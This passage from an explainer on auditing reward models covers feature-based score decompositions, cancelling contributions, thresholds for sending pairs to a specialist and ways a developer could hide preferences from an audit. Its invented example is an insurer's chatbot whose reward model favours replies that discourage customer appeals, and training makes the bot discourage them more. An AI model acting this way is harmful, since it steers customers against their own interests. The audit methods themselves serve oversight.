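The table doesn't establish Oprea and Bâra's claim that the improvement comes from interactions between the signals. They infer this because each signal alone barely distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. But the four separate gains in AUC sum to 0.16, while adding all four signals together gains 0.10, so the signals seem to overlap. At least one signal's name is also doubtful, because the refusal indicator is active on about 72% of both preferred and rejected responses and so probably detects more than refusals.

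The last term is a problem for an audit because it gives toxicity a different weight in every response. An auditor could report vᵀf under headings, but she would have to put wᵀh and hᵀUf on the unexplained line. Oprea and Bâra don't report how large those two terms are. If these terms make up most of the score, the four readable signals explain little of it.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, one global score and constraints that a program can check into a single reward. This reward outperformed the same judge models used on their own, and one version had the best overall score on RewardBench 2 among the systems compared. The program's checks are fully auditable, but the global score is opaque, so an auditor should treat it as unexplained until she has described what affects it.

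### An invented example: the claims assistant

In this invented example, an insurance company's chatbot writes to customers whose claims the company has refused. An auditor has fitted 128 discovered features to the reward model's scores and grouped most of them under three headings. For one customer, the reward model scores reply A 1.40 points higher than reply B.

| Line | Net contribution | Gross contribution | Net as a share of 1.40 |
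|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.60 | 0.60 | 43% |
| Tone | +0.25 | 1.15 | 18% |
| Length | +0.10 | 0.10 | 7% |
| Unexplained | +0.45 | 0.45 | 32% |

The auditor set a limit of 20% in advance, so this pair goes to a specialist. It would have passed a check on agreement alone, because the three named lines add up to 0.95 in favour of reply A, which the reward model also scores higher.

### Features that cancel

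The +0.25 on the tone line also combines opposite effects, +0.70 for sounding reassuring and −0.45 for acknowledging the customer's complaint. The company's policy requires both, so the reward model is penalizing a required behavior. A reader who saw only the total would conclude that the model mildly rewards good tone.

The gross contribution prevents this. It adds up the sizes of the individual contributions and ignores their signs:

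gross_G = Σ |vⱼ (fⱼ(x, y₁) − fⱼ(x, y₂))|.

For tone, the gross contribution is 0.70 + 0.45 = 1.15, more than four times the net contribution. When the gross contribution is more than twice the net, the auditor could show the separate features or split the heading in two.

Chen and colleagues limit cancellation by forbidding negative weights on the subscales, and on facts that should only raise the risk. An auditor can't use that rule, because she is describing weights that already exist. If she forced the weight on acknowledging complaints to be zero or higher, the penalty would move to the unexplained line, and the report would no longer name the feature. Positive weights also don't prevent cancellation between two responses, since each may be better on a different feature.

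Gross contributions can also mislead when two features are near-duplicates. The fitting procedure can give one a weight of +10 and the other −9.5, which has almost the same effect as a single weight of +0.5. The gross figure would be very large even though the features aren't in conflict. The auditor should merge such features, or penalise large weights, before calculating gross contributions.

Contributions can also cancel when averaged over many pairs. If the auditor subtracts the responses in random order, a feature that adds a point to every winner will have an average contribution of about zero. She should always subtract the losing response from the winning one, and report each feature's average absolute contribution next to its average contribution.

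### When to call in a specialist

Even a limit of 20% can create a lot of work. In the earlier example where the readable part explained 96% of the variance, the unexplained part would exceed 20% of the difference in exactly half of all pairs. Many of these pairs differ so little that even a tiny unexplained amount is a large share of the difference.

The auditor can therefore add a minimum size for the unexplained amount. A minimum of 0.3 points leaves about a quarter of the pairs in that example. Amounts below that change the probability in the Bradley–Terry formula by at most 7.5 percentage points. If that still leaves too many pairs, the specialist can take a random sample from each group of prompts.

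The percentage rule already covers reversals. If the named lines favour one reply and the reward model favours the other, the unexplained amount is larger than the whole difference, so its share is over 100%.

However, the minimum size makes the rule miss small, steady preferences. For example, a feature that adds 0.2 points to every reply that has it would never trigger the rule. The auditor should therefore also call in the specialist if the average unexplained amount rises after training.

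In the claims example, the specialist opens the unexplained line and finds that one discovered feature contributes 0.38 of the 0.45 points. Its automatic description, "mentions reviews and deadlines", fits none of the headings. She reads the replies with the highest values for this feature and finds sentences such as "Decisions like this are rarely changed on review". She runs the double-rewrite test on 100 replies, and the versions that discourage an appeal score 0.35 points higher on average. The feature now gets its own line, "discourages appeals: +0.38", and the unexplained share falls to 5%.

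The auditor then applies the same weights and headings to replies from the trained chatbot. The new line contributed an average of 0.02 points per reply before training and 0.21 after, so training has made the chatbot discourage appeals more often.

### Three bases for the claims assistant

The figures in this table are also invented. The reader test measures how much better readers' predictions are than those of people without a report. Recovered signal uses the reward model's own choices as labels.

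| Basis | Reader test | Recovered signal | Causal test (double rewrite) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three named attributes | +19 points | 71% | All 3 pass | 4 days |
| 128 discovered features, ungrouped | +2 points | 94% | 88 of 128 pass | 15 days |
| The same features in a two-level report | +17 points | 83% from the headings, 94% with the unassigned features | All 3 headings pass, as does "discourages appeals" | 22 days, plus specialist time |

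The two-level report is the best choice here because it is nearly as readable as the short list and gives the specialist something to investigate. Much of the benefit comes from the unexplained line, though, and the auditor could add one to the three named attributes in an afternoon. That line would have flagged the same pair if the gap was as large, but the specialist would have had to find the cause by reading replies, without a discovered feature to point her towards appeals. A company with little money could reasonably start with the short list and an unexplained line, and pay for the rich basis only if many pairs exceed the limit.

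Rudin describes a rule for choosing short models that adds a term only if it reduces the error by at least a fixed amount, such as 1%. This rule is sensible for accuracy and tone, but it would reject "discourages appeals" if few of the test pairs involved appeals. Any feature that the policy covers should have a line in the report, however little it reduces the average error.

### Who could game the report

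The developer has the strongest motive. Rudin points out that companies that profit from black-box models don't necessarily suffer the consequences when those models make mistakes, and the same could be true of an insurer whose chatbot talks customers out of filing appeals.

The easiest trick is to choose pairs with large score differences. An unexplained 0.45 points is 32% of a 1.40-point difference but only 18% of a 2.50-point one, so the same hidden preference would fall below the limit. An independent auditor can prevent this by drawing her own pairs from real customer prompts and checking the unexplained amount in points as well as percentages.

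A developer could also put the awkward feature under a vague heading. If "service quality" includes discouraging appeals, nothing suspicious appears in the unexplained line and the totals are still correct. The auditor can ask someone who hasn't seen the weights to sort the features under the headings again, using their descriptions and example replies. If the totals change a lot, the developer needs to explain the original grouping.

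Adding features until the gap disappears is harder to spot from the report alone. With 400 features and 500 test pairs, a weighted sum can fit much of the score by chance. The auditor should recalculate the unexplained line on pairs not used in the fitting, where a chance fit will fail. She should also score a few hundred responses with the deployed reward model to confirm that it is the model described in the report.

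If the developer chose the auditor and pays her, she may have a motive to please it by raising the limits or closing cases quickly. If someone else holds a dated copy of the limits from before the work begins, they can tell whether she raised them. A second auditor can check the closed cases by reopening a random sample and comparing conclusions.

Finally, the independent auditor can test the whole process by secretly modifying a copy of the reward model to add 0.4 points whenever a reply tells the customer to phone instead of writing. She then has the developer's team produce a report on that copy. The bonus should appear as its own line or raise the unexplained share on the affected pairs. If the report includes it under "tone" instead, the headings are so loose that the team can put any effect under them.
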